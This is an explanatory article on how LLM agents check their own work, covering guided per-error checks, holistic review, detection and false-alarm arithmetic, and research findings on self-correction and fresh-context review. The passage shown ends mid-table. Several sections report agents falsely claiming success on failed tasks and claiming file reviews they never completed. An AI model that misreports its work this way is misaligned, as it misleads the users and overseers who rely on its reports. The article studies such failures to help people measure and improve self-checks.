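# Guided and unguided self-checking by LLM agents: per-error checks, holistic review and revision loops

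## What a self-check is and the two ways to run one

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. An LLM agent is an LLM with tools that let it open files, run commands and read the results, working over many steps until it submits a finished piece of work. Agents make errors, so the people who build them usually want them to do a self-check, which means looking over their own work before anyone else has to. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of agents that write engineering simulations, uses the term for any checks an agent makes on its own code before submitting it.

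Self-checking is already routine. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten command-line agents. The agents ran some check on a finished solution in 99.5% of cases, but the checks caught only about 61% of the wrong solutions. A pass from an agent's own check is therefore limited evidence that the work is right. In the engineering study, some agents also passed their own tests and then submitted code that failed the independent benchmark.

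The generator is the model or agent that produces the output, and the checker is the person, script or model that judges it. In a self-check, the same model does both, although it may check under another prompt or in a new session. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), uses the term "cross-model correction" for cases where a second model gives the feedback or makes the revision.

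### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

A full self-check has three stages, which are detecting that something is wrong, locating the error and repairing it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues call these verification, localization and correction in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), and their method runs them separately. The model first judges whether its answer is right. If not, it names the first faulty step in its reasoning. The software then cuts the reasoning off just before that step, and the model rewrites the rest. Kamoi and colleagues instead divide the process into an initial response, feedback and refinement, where feedback covers both detecting and locating the error.

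A check can succeed at one stage and fail at the next, so it helps to keep the stages separate. An agent may rightly conclude that an expense claim is wrong but blame the hotel bill when the error is in the taxi fare, and so change a line that was correct. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method in which one model drafts, criticises and revises. The paper examined 35 cases where the revision had not helped. In 33% of them the feedback pointed to the wrong place, in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix, and in the other 6% the model carried out good feedback badly. The sample is small and the models are old, but a builder who logs only "revised, still wrong" cannot tell these failures apart.

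Not every check needs all three stages. If a person will correct the work anyway, the check may only need to flag a bad output.

### One expense report, checked both ways

For example, an agent might turn a folder of receipts into an expense report for a business trip. Each expense line gives a date, vendor, amount and currency, and the last line gives the total. The company knows from earlier reports that the agent makes six kinds of error: a wrong total, a missing receipt, a duplicate line, a wrong currency, an invented vendor and a date outside the trip.

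A guided self-check asks about named error types or requirements, one at a time. For the expense report it would ask the following.

| Known error | Question | What the checker needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong total | Do the amounts add up to the stated total? | The report |
| Missing receipt | Is there a receipt in the folder for every line? | The report and the folder |
| Duplicate line | Do any two lines rest on the same receipt? | The report and the receipts |
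| Wrong currency | Is the currency on each line the one on its receipt? | The report and the receipts |
| Invented vendor | Is the vendor on each line the one on its receipt? | The report and the receipts |
| Date outside the trip | Does every date fall within the trip? | The report and the travel dates |

Each row describes a validation function, which is a check for one error type that returns pass or fail with a reason. For the wrong currency, the result might read "fail: line 7 is in euros, the receipt is in pounds". The check can be a few lines of code, as for the total, or a narrow question to a model, as for a vendor's name on a creased receipt. With the reason, whoever makes the repair knows which line to open, so no separate locating stage is needed.

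An unguided self-check, or holistic review, gives the model the whole output and no list of errors to look for. The prompt can be as short as "Read this expense report. Is anything wrong with it?"

Each kind of check can miss errors. Suppose the agent files a team dinner under lodging. None of the six questions is about categories, so the report passes all six, but a model reading freely might notice the mistake. The open question, however, doesn't require the model to compare line 7 with its receipt, so the model may read a whole tidy report and approve it without making that comparison.

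Researchers have prompted models to correct their own answers since at least 2022, when Bai and colleagues did so for harmful responses, as Kamoi and colleagues note in their survey. A well-known method of each kind followed in 2023. In March, Madaan and colleagues published Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own draft and revises it, up to four times in their tests. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 percentage points, but on grade-school mathematics it was 0.2 points at most, which they attributed to the model's inability to tell whether there was an error at all. Six months later, *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method based on planned questions. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft's claims, answers them and then writes a corrected version. If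 the draft gives the dates of a war, one question is when the war started and ended. Both methods are still standard baselines, and Samanta and colleagues tested their own method against them.

Neither Self-Refine nor Chain-of-Verification fits its label perfectly. The Self-Refine prompt for making code more readable is free critique, because it has the model give one suggestion of any kind. But the prompt for dialogue has the model score ten named qualities, including relevance, safety and fluency, and the prompt for inventing acronyms has five. Those prompts list what to look at but have the model assess everything at once, which puts them somewhere between a guided and an unguided check. Chain-of-Verification uses a list, but the model writes a new one for each draft, whereas the expense list comes from a record of past errors and stays the same from one report to the next.

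### Three separate choices

A builder can decide separately whether a self-check works from a list (guided), whether it sees external feedback (grounded), and whether it runs outside the generator's own context (independent). People often use these terms as if the three came together.

External feedback is information that the generator did not produce, such as a test result, a source document or a correct answer. A checker that reads only the finished expense report has no external feedback, but it gets some if it reopens the receipts or runs a script to add up the lines, because the script computes the sum instead of the model. Kamoi and colleagues are stricter and call a correction intrinsic when the checking step has the same information as the drafting step. By their definition, the receipts add no new information because the agent had them from the start, though reopening them can still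 correct a misreading.

A check can have external feedback without a list. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agents that reason and act, distinguish "reflective" feedback, where a model criticises its own reasoning, from "validator-driven" feedback, where a test or a simulator returns success or failure and the agent tries again. An accounting system that rejects the expense report without giving a reason would be a validator of this sort. The agent would learn that the report has a fault but would get no help finding it.

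A check can also have a list without external feedback. The list contains knowledge about the agent's habits, gathered from other reports, but by itself it adds no new facts about the current case. The question "is the currency on line 7 right?" directs attention to line 7 but doesn't provide what the receipt shows. If the agent misread pounds as euros while drafting, and the checker sees only the report, the checker has no evidence to contradict the draft.

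This knowledge can still help, because a model does not always use what it knows. Dhuliawala and colleagues asked Llama 65B for lists such as politicians born in a given city, and only about 17% of the names it gave were correct. When they asked about each name separately, the model answered about 70% of the questions correctly without a search engine or other tool. On biographies, a system that could search the web still did better on very rare facts, presumably because the model had little to recall about them.

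Some studies use "guided" for something stronger than a list of errors to check. In *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks* (2023), guided analysis means telling the model that the response it is analyzing may be harmful. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) took 26 failed programming tasks and gave the model the category of fault that the researchers had already identified in its reasoning on each one. Such a cue is external feedback, because it tells the model that this particular output is faulty and in what way. A standing list of six errors leaves open whether the report being checked has any of them, so results obtained with such cues should not be read as evidence for checking against a list.

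The same confusion can affect unguided checks. For the mathematics task, Madaan and colleagues used the correct answer to decide when the loop should move to its next step, so a builder who copies their prompts but has no answer key is running a different check.

The last choice is the context, the text the model is given when it judges. A checker in the generator's own context sees the draft and all the work that led to it. A fresh context holds only what the builder puts there. Chain-of-Verification has versions that use the same model, with the same knowledge, but differ in context. In the "joint" version, the model plans and answers its questions in one prompt that includes the draft. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft, so that it cannot just repeat what the draft says.

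*RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate robots, offers a more recent example. The agents often declared a task complete when it had failed. In an analysis of 23 tasks, a fresh judge looked at only the final camera frames that the agent had already received, and it recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. New information cannot explain the difference, but the fresh context may not explain all of it, because the judge also had a narrower job.

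### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and coverage

Suppose the agent writes 100 expense reports. An accountant checks them all and finds that 20 contain one error each. The six validation functions run on the same reports, and a report is flagged if it fails any of them.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports | 15 (detected errors) | 5 (missed errors) | 20 |
| Correct reports | 8 (false alarms) | 72 (correct passes) | 80 |
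| All reports | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Luo and colleagues use the same four outcomes and add a fifth for checks that crash, time out or otherwise give no usable result. A builder should also count these separately, because a report has not passed the check if the script could not open a receipt.

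Coverage is the share of actual errors that belong to a type on the list. If 16 of the 20 errors are among the six known types, coverage is 80%. Coverage limits what the guided check can detect, since even six perfect validation functions would miss the other four errors. The 75% detection rate is the 80% coverage multiplied by the share of listed errors that the functions caught (15 of 16, or 94%). Better questions could catch one more error, but only a longer list or an unguided review could catch the remaining four.

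This arithmetic assumes that each flag is raised for the right reason. But a check might flag a wrong report because of a line that is correct, and a simple count would record that as a success. Stricter studies exclude such cases. For example, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests whether models notice out-of-date clauses in documents, counts a catch only when the model flags the planted fault itself.

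Detection and false-alarm rates are of little use without each other. A check that flags every report detects 100% of errors, but it also flags every correct report. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark on medical physics calculations, a crude checker did no calculation and flagged any result outside the usual range. It detected 37% of the planted errors and flagged 5% of the correct results.

The share of alarms worth acting on also depends on how common errors are. In the table, 15 of the 23 flagged reports are wrong, or 65%. If the agent improved until only 10 reports in 1,000 were wrong, the same check would flag seven or eight of the bad reports and 99 of the 990 good ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real. *MedPhysBench* makes a similar calculation. Half of its test items contain an error, but if only 1% did, at most 9% of the alarms from seven of the models would point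 to a real error.

These rates describe only the check. Two more rates describe what happens once the agent acts on a flag. The correction rate measures how often wrong outputs become right, and the corruption rate measures how often right outputs become wrong.

### Two meanings of "sensitivity"

Many papers instead report "sensitivity" and "specificity", terms borrowed from medical testing, but disagree on what counts as a positive. Some treat a caught fault as the positive case, which makes sensitivity the detection rate. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* follows this convention but calls the rate "recall". Others treat the acceptance of a good output as the positive case. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines sensitivity as the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal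 Judges* (2026) also treats acceptance as the "yes" response. For the expense reports, the first convention gives a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90% (72 of 80), and the second swaps the two figures.

Mixing them up can ruin a calculation. Lee and colleagues give a formula for estimating how many outputs are really correct from the share that an imperfect checker accepts:

true share correct = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

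Here p is the share of outputs that the checker accepts, q₁ is its sensitivity in their sense, and q₀ is its specificity, the chance that it rejects a wrong output. The check on the expense reports accepts 77%, with q₁ at 0.90 and q₀ at 0.75. The formula gives 0.52 / 0.65, or 80% correct, which matches the accountant's count. Swapping q₁ and q₀ gives 0.67 / 0.65, or 103%, which is impossible. With other numbers, the same mistake would give a plausible result, so before using a published figure it is safest to check whether its denominator is the wrong outputs or the correct ones.

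## How often agents catch and repair their own errors

### Findings from 2023 and 2024

The first careful tests of self-checking gave discouraging results. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 solve 200 grade-school mathematics problems, review its answers and answer again. It got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. In another run the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, and accuracy rose to 97.5%. So GPT-4 could fix some of its errors, but without the answer key it introduced more errors than it fixed.

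The size of the loss depended on the task and the prompt. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, one review lowered the accuracy of the older GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options were plausible enough for the model to switch to them once the prompt had cast doubt on its first choice. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0% when prompted for "any serious problems", but only to 91.0% when prompted to verify and explain its answer. The two prompts' results differ by six answers out of 200, which is only weak evidence that the wording mattered. None of the prompts tested raised accuracy.

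Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine raised scores from 44% to 67% on a task that requires writing text containing a given set of words. Huang and colleagues repeated the task with the full requirements in the first prompt, and the first draft scored 81.8%. Running the same review loop on that draft lowered the score to 75.1%. Some apparent self-correction therefore comes from giving the model requirements that the first prompt left out. A builder can test for this by putting the check's requirements into the original task.

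Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) studied finding errors and repairing them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and recorded the first wrong step in each, if there was one. GPT-4 was the best at finding that step, but was right only 52.87% of the time. PaLM 2, the only model judging its own work, was right about 25% of the time at most. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on which step was the first wrong one.

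The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its first error was and had it restart from that point. It reached the right answer in 18% to 44% of the cases it had got wrong, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when it restarted from a random step. Knowing the location clearly helped, but the model still left more than half of its wrong answers wrong on every puzzle, so the paper's title overstates its ability to correct errors.

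In their survey of work up to May 2024, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that a prompted model can correct itself on general tasks from its own feedback alone. They traced many reported successes to correction loops that used the correct answers, or to weak prompts for the first draft. They found that self-correction works with reliable external feedback. It can also work without such feedback on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, Dhuliawala and colleagues had a model check lists of politicians name by name. This exception matters for guided checks, which try to break one hard judgment into several easy ones.

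Results from a later benchmark, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), look more favourable. The researchers applied a range of correction methods to about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and averaged the results over several models. Self-Refine raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 86.5% to 91.7%, and on GPQA, graduate-level science questions with four options each, from 18.6% to 40.7%. However, random guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so the lower starting score suggests a fault other than bad reasoning, such as answers in a form that the scoring program could not read.

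*The Calibration Floor* (2026) documents that problem. In models of up to about 12 billion parameters, most of the apparent effect of self-correction came from changes in how many answers the scoring program could read. The more informative result from Tie and colleagues concerns Reflexion, in which the model writes notes on its failed attempts. Without external tools, Reflexion lowered accuracy on five of six datasets, by 10 to 19 points. With tools, it raised accuracy on all six, which fits the survey's conclusion about external feedback.

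### Ten terminal agents

A September 2026 study by Luo and colleagues gives the most detailed account so far of what happens when command-line agents check their own work. Ten agents attempted each of the 89 tasks in the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark three times. The software around the agents didn't instruct them to test anything before submitting, so the models themselves chose to run the checks.

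An agent never marks a version of its work as the first draft. It writes a file, runs it, edits it and runs it again, and the final score doesn't show whether a check led the agent to fix an error or the work was right all along. Luo and colleagues therefore had three language models read the record of each attempt and vote on which command first completed a solution and what the agent's next checks showed. The researchers then opened a fresh copy of the task, replayed the agent's commands through that command and ran the official scoring program on the result.

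The replay gave a valid score in 98% of cases. The votes are less certain, because the individual models matched the human labels only 77% to 87% of the time on 20 hand-reviewed records.

In one attempt, the agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. Its first complete proof was wrong. The agent ran the Coq compiler, which identified the faulty line. It then rewrote that part, and the compiler accepted the new proof. Luo and colleagues would count this as a detected error that the agent repaired.

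| Measure | Average | Range across the ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| First solutions that were right | 31.93% | 12–49% |
| Wrong first solutions that the check detected | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| Error signals that were correct | 92.65% | 85–99% |
| Right first solutions that passed the check | 90.25% | 87–93% |
| Passed solutions that were right | 51.52% | 30–67% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 24–76% |
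| Final solutions that were right | 57.34% | 27–79% |

The detection rate is slightly inflated because Luo and colleagues count an error as detected if the check's output shows it, even when the agent at first overlooks it. Some errors may therefore have gone unrepaired because the agent did not notice them in the output.

Nearly four in ten wrong solutions escaped detection, but accuracy still rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last, and by at least 14.6 points for every agent. Repairs of detected errors explain only part of this gain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 50.8% of its first solutions wrong, its checks exposed 49.6% of those, and it repaired 75.5% of the exposed ones. Together, these rates account for a gain of 19 points, but its accuracy rose by 29. The labels cover only the first round of checks, so the other ten points presumably came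 from later checks or from further work on solutions that had already passed.

These agents also had external feedback. Luo and colleagues counted a check only if the agent obtained evidence from the computer, such as a test result or a compiler error, so a remark that the work looked correct did not count. GPT-4 had no such feedback when it reviewed its mathematics in the study by Huang and colleagues. The two results are therefore compatible, and the 25-point gain does not show how much an agent would improve its own expense report by rereading it.

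### What a pass is worth

On average, a solution that passed the agent's own check was right only 51.52% of the time. That sounds like a coin toss, but before the check only 31.93% of the solutions were right, so a pass did carry some information. The figure also can't be transferred to another agent or task, because it depends on how often the first solution is right. The general formula is:

share of passes that are right = a × c / (a × c + (1 − a) × m)

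Here a is the share of first solutions that are right, c is the share of right solutions that pass, and m is the share of wrong solutions that pass. The study's averages give c = 0.90 and m = 0.39, if the few checks without a usable result count as passes. For 100 solutions, this gives the following results.

| Right first solutions | Right and passed | Wrong and passed | Passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
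| 30 | 27 | 27 | 50% |
| 50 | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 80 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| 95 | 86 | 2 | 98% |

Work that passes the same check is therefore about 50% likely to be correct when the task is hard and about 90% likely when it is easier. Most of that difference comes from the agent's accuracy before the check. If 80 of 100 solutions are right, a user who trusts them all without checking is right 80% of the time, and a pass raises that to about 90%. A pass multiplies the odds that the work is right by about 2.3 (0.90 divided by 0.39), whatever the agent's accuracy before the check.

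Error flags, by contrast, become less reliable as more first solutions are right, as they did for the expense reports. Around 94% of flags are correct when 30 of 100 first solutions are right, but only about 61% are when 80 are right. An agent that is usually right should therefore investigate a flag before changing anything.

The table assumes that the detection rate stays at 61% as the agent improves, which is doubtful. The four agents with the most accurate first solutions detected only 49% to 58% of their errors. At a detection rate of 50%, when 80 of 100 first solutions are right, a solution that passes the check would be right about 88% of the time instead of 90%. The difference is small because there are few wrong solutions to miss, but builders should still use rates measured on their own agent and kind of task.

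### Telling the model only whether it was right

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, July 2026) separates failures to detect errors from failures to repair them. The study tested five models on 709 multiple-choice items, each with a mathematics question, a selected answer that might be wrong and four pieces of reasoning. The model had to pick the reasoning that best matched the selected answer. In ordinary self-reflection, the model then saw its choice again and could keep or change it. In a second condition, the researchers also told the model whether its choice was right, without revealing the correct one.

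With that one bit of information, all five models were more accurate than with ordinary self-reflection, by 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) to 7.4 points (GPT-4o). DeepSeek-R1 had little room to improve because 94.8% of its first answers were correct.

The repairs were less impressive. After learning that a choice was wrong, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large found the right one about 17% of the time, GPT-4o 33%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and DeepSeek-R1 41%. Guessing at random among the other three choices would succeed 33% of the time. Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large did worse than that, so they had trouble with repair as well as detection.

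Part of the gain came from keeping right answers. The models kept at least 97% of the choices that the researchers had confirmed. Llama's accuracy, for instance, fell from 77.6% to 75.7% with ordinary self-reflection but rose to 81.6% with the extra information. About a third of that 5.9-point difference is the 1.9-point drop that the confirmation prevented.

Without help, the models could detect some of their errors. They changed wrong choices roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but accuracy barely changed, partly because the new choice was often wrong too. When rating film reviews from 1 to 10, they changed accurate and inaccurate ratings about equally often, and reflection made all five models less accurate. The prompt, which presented the earlier rating as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree, caused some of this harm. Accuracy fell less when the researchers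 told the model to revise only if it could identify a specific error.

Two newer models did no better on the mathematics items after reviewing their answers without external feedback. GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) attributes more of the failure to detection. Four small open models had to state their confidence after each step of a mathematics solution. These statements scored between 0.50 and 0.56 at distinguishing wrong steps from correct ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers inserted a statement of 10% confidence at the step containing the error, the share of solutions that the models went on to correct was 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points higher than with a statement of 95%. But inserting the 10% statement after a correct step reduced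 the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points.

Both experiments show that models tend to act on a signal of error whether or not it is true, so a check with many false alarms can undo the gains from the errors it catches. The experiments differ in how much a true signal helped, which seems to depend on the model and the task. A builder can measure this by giving the agent a sample of its known failures, telling it only that they are wrong, and counting the repairs.

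### Do stronger models make errors that are harder to correct?

A better model makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones might be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, January 2026) proposed this as the "error depth hypothesis". Three models attempted 500 of the more complex problems in a grade-school mathematics dataset, and Li then asked each model to check and correct its wrong solutions.

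| Model | Right at first | Errors | Detected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |

The strongest model corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li's explanation is that weaker models mostly make arithmetic errors, which they can fix on a second look, while stronger models misread the problem or choose the wrong approach. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. A model can also correct errors it doesn't detect. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions when asked whether they were correct, but got 29% right when asked to check and correct them, presumably by solving the problem again.

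The evidence for the hypothesis is weak. DeepSeek's 16.7% is 5 corrections out of 30, and its 95% confidence interval is 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors, so a model that misunderstood a problem may have mislabelled the mistake. Li reports that hints about the location of the error hurt every model, but DeepSeek improved with hints in the paper's results, from 5 corrections to 8.

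The terminal-agent study is a larger test. The last column below shows the share of all wrong first solutions that the first round of checks exposed and the agent then repaired (detection rate × repair rate).

| Agent's model | First solutions right | Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Detected and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20% | 72% | 25% | 18% |
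| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 25% | 63% | 36% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25% | 71% | 31% | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 55% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 68% | 33% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 76% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 37% |

Here, the stronger agents detected a smaller share of their errors but repaired a far larger share of those they detected. Overall, they corrected a larger share of their wrong solutions than most of the weaker agents did, the reverse of what Li found. Similarly, in the one-bit experiment, DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate of the five models and fixed the largest share of its answers known to be wrong.

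The difficulty of the tasks that strong agents fail does not seem to explain the lower detection rates. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge their own and one another's answers. To control for difficulty, they compared detection on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. A checker built on Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how often checkers caught errors.

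Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the errors. Weak models contradict themselves or make other slips that are visible in the text. Strong models more often miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution reads well but reaches a wrong answer. These checkers had no tools and mostly judged other models' work, but the pattern matches the terminal agents' behavior.

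The hypothesis holds for detection but not for repair. A builder who moves an agent to a stronger model should expect fewer errors and better repairs, but should also expect the check to miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

### The newest agents

Agents released later in 2026 still miss many of their errors. Studies of these agents mostly measure what an agent reports at the end, so their figures are not detection rates in the sense used by Luo and colleagues.

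*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent built a software feature in several stages on top of its own earlier code, without being told whether a stage had failed. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. This rate should be much higher than a first-pass miss rate, because it covers only errors that the agent's checks had already missed in the previous stage. Still, it suggests that an agent that misses an error before moving to the next stage is unlikely to notice it later without being told. The agents' tests rarely covered earlier stages. After a failed stage, the agents implemented the next stage's new behaviour correctly only 22.6% of the time, compared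 with 70.2% after a successful stage.

Agents in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), another benchmark of this kind, reported 52% of their failed steps as complete, with no mention of a failing check or missing requirement. They gave the same clean report on 73% of the steps they passed. A clean report therefore multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.4, compared with 2.3 for a passed check in the terminal-agent study. Here the stronger agents did better. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its steps and gave a clean report on 26% of those failures, while Grok 4.7 failed 86% and gave a clean report on 82% of them.

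In one failure from that benchmark, an agent ran real tests and got accurate feedback, but was still misled because the tests covered too little of the task. Claude Fable 5.1 was writing a program that lays out web pages, and the program passed every test the agent could see. However, it wrongly sized "floats", elements that text flows around. Only 2 of the visible tests dealt with floats, while the hidden tests included 22.

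The range is similar for robot control. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 34.2% or 26.8%, depending on the software around it. Some failed attempts hit a time or tool limit before the agent made any claim, which lowers the percentages but doesn't show that the agent knew it had failed.

An agent may also report a check it did not carry out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not open every file, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final message either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything. The arithmetic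 above for a passed check is based on checks that Luo and colleagues could see in the agents' logs. A builder who uses it should likewise confirm the pass in the log, not rely on the agent's closing message.

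## Who should run the check: the same context, a fresh one or another model

A check can miss an error for the same reason the generator made it. This has four common causes, and a list of known errors helps with some more than others.

| Cause | On the expense report | Can a list help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The agent doesn't know which of two currencies a "kr" on a receipt stands for | Only if an item supplies the fact or sends the checker to a source |
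| Misreading of the task | The agent uses today's exchange rate, but the company requires the rate on the day of purchase | Yes, if an item states the rule; no, if it only asks whether the report follows the rule |
| Earlier reasoning still in view | The agent decided while drafting that a blurred "£" was a "€", and the checker reads that decision first | Partly, because an item can send the checker back to the receipt |
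| Acceptance of its own text | The checker passes a line that it would question in someone else's report | Partly, because a narrow question leaves less room for general approval |

Who writes the list also matters. A person who knows the exchange-rate rule can write it into an item, but an agent that has misread the rule will probably repeat the mistake in the questions it writes.

### How well a model judges its own answers

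*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model accepts its own wrong answers. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. The researchers then showed it each question with its answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers, for a detection rate of 32%, and rejected 2% of its right ones (the false-alarm rate).

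The researchers also supplied wrong answers for 1,929 of the questions, written by GPT-4o at three levels of plausibility. For example, if the right answer were Canberra, a plausible wrong answer might be Sydney, a clearly wrong one Paris, and an unrelated one "trombone".

| Wrong answer shown to Gemma | Accepted | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 59% | 41% |
| Supplied, plausible | 31% | 69% |
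| Supplied, related but clearly wrong | 11% | 89% |
| Supplied, unrelated | 2% | 98% |

Missing knowledge alone could explain the gap between the first two rows, so the gap doesn't prove that Gemma was lenient with its own work. Gemma's own wrong answers all came from questions it had failed, whereas it could answer most of the questions behind the supplied wrong answers. The table does show that testing a check with planted errors can be misleading. A builder who planted obvious errors could measure a detection rate of about 90% for a check that catches fewer than half of the model's real errors.

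Kumaran and colleagues also looked for a signal of error inside Gemma by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on its activations at the line break just after the answer, before the request to check it. On wrong answers, the probe scored 0.96 at predicting whether Gemma would accept or flag the answer, compared with 0.70 for Gemma's stated confidence (0.5 is chance), so Gemma's verdict was largely settled before the request.

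Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers and got about a third of those right. The probe also predicted which changes would succeed, though only slightly better than chance (0.61). Gemma's stated confidence did not predict this (0.52). On the supplied wrong answers, the probe scored between 0.81 and 0.86. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, showed the same pattern.

These results are of limited use for building a check. The score of 0.96 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer is correct, so the probe would mostly agree with Gemma when Gemma wrongly accepts an answer. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, which a commercial service may not provide.

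### The self-correction blind spot

To separate missing knowledge from a failure to use it, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, kept the error the same and changed only its apparent author. The same wrong statement appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Tsui then measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (share right with the error in the model's reply / share right with the error in the user's message)

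If a model recovers from 60% of the errors in a user's message but only 21% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Missing knowledge can't explain this gap, because the models could correct the same errors when a user appeared to have made them.

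Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, which contains few passages where a writer makes an error, notices it and corrects it. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training. Models trained to reason at length before answering had a small blind spot or none, so agents built on them should be less affected.

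Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these were presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, possibly because they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. A builder therefore can't treat 64.5% as the share of real errors that presenting the work as someone else's would recover. Moreover, the models in the main experiment continued their replies without any instruction to check, so an explicit self-check may already remove part of the gap, as "Wait" did.

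### Reviewing in a fresh context

A fresh context removes the draft's history and the appearance that the checker wrote the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models fix real software bugs and rate the correctness of their own patches, then compared the ratings with test results. On a scale from 0.5 to 1, ratings made in the same reply as the patch scored 0.89 at separating working patches from failing ones. Ratings made later in the same conversation scored 0.92, and those made in a new context scored 0.99. The models mostly overrated their failing patches.

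Where the work appeared in the conversation mattered more than telling the model who wrote it. In a related test on insecure code, telling the model in a new context that it had written the patch changed its average rating by only about half a point out of ten.

When Khullar and colleagues inserted another model's patch into the conversation as if the checker had written it, the score stayed at 0.99. The ratings got worse only when the checker had written the patch itself, so the conversation format alone was not enough to cause the drop. A builder who tests a same-context check on another model's work may therefore overestimate how well it will do on the agent's own. The patches were written in a single step, so the size of the effect in a long agent session is unknown.

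*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a weaker benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, under four conditions.

| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same session, one review | 28% | 26% |
| Same session, second review | 23% | 21% |
| Fresh context with the original request | 22% | 27% |
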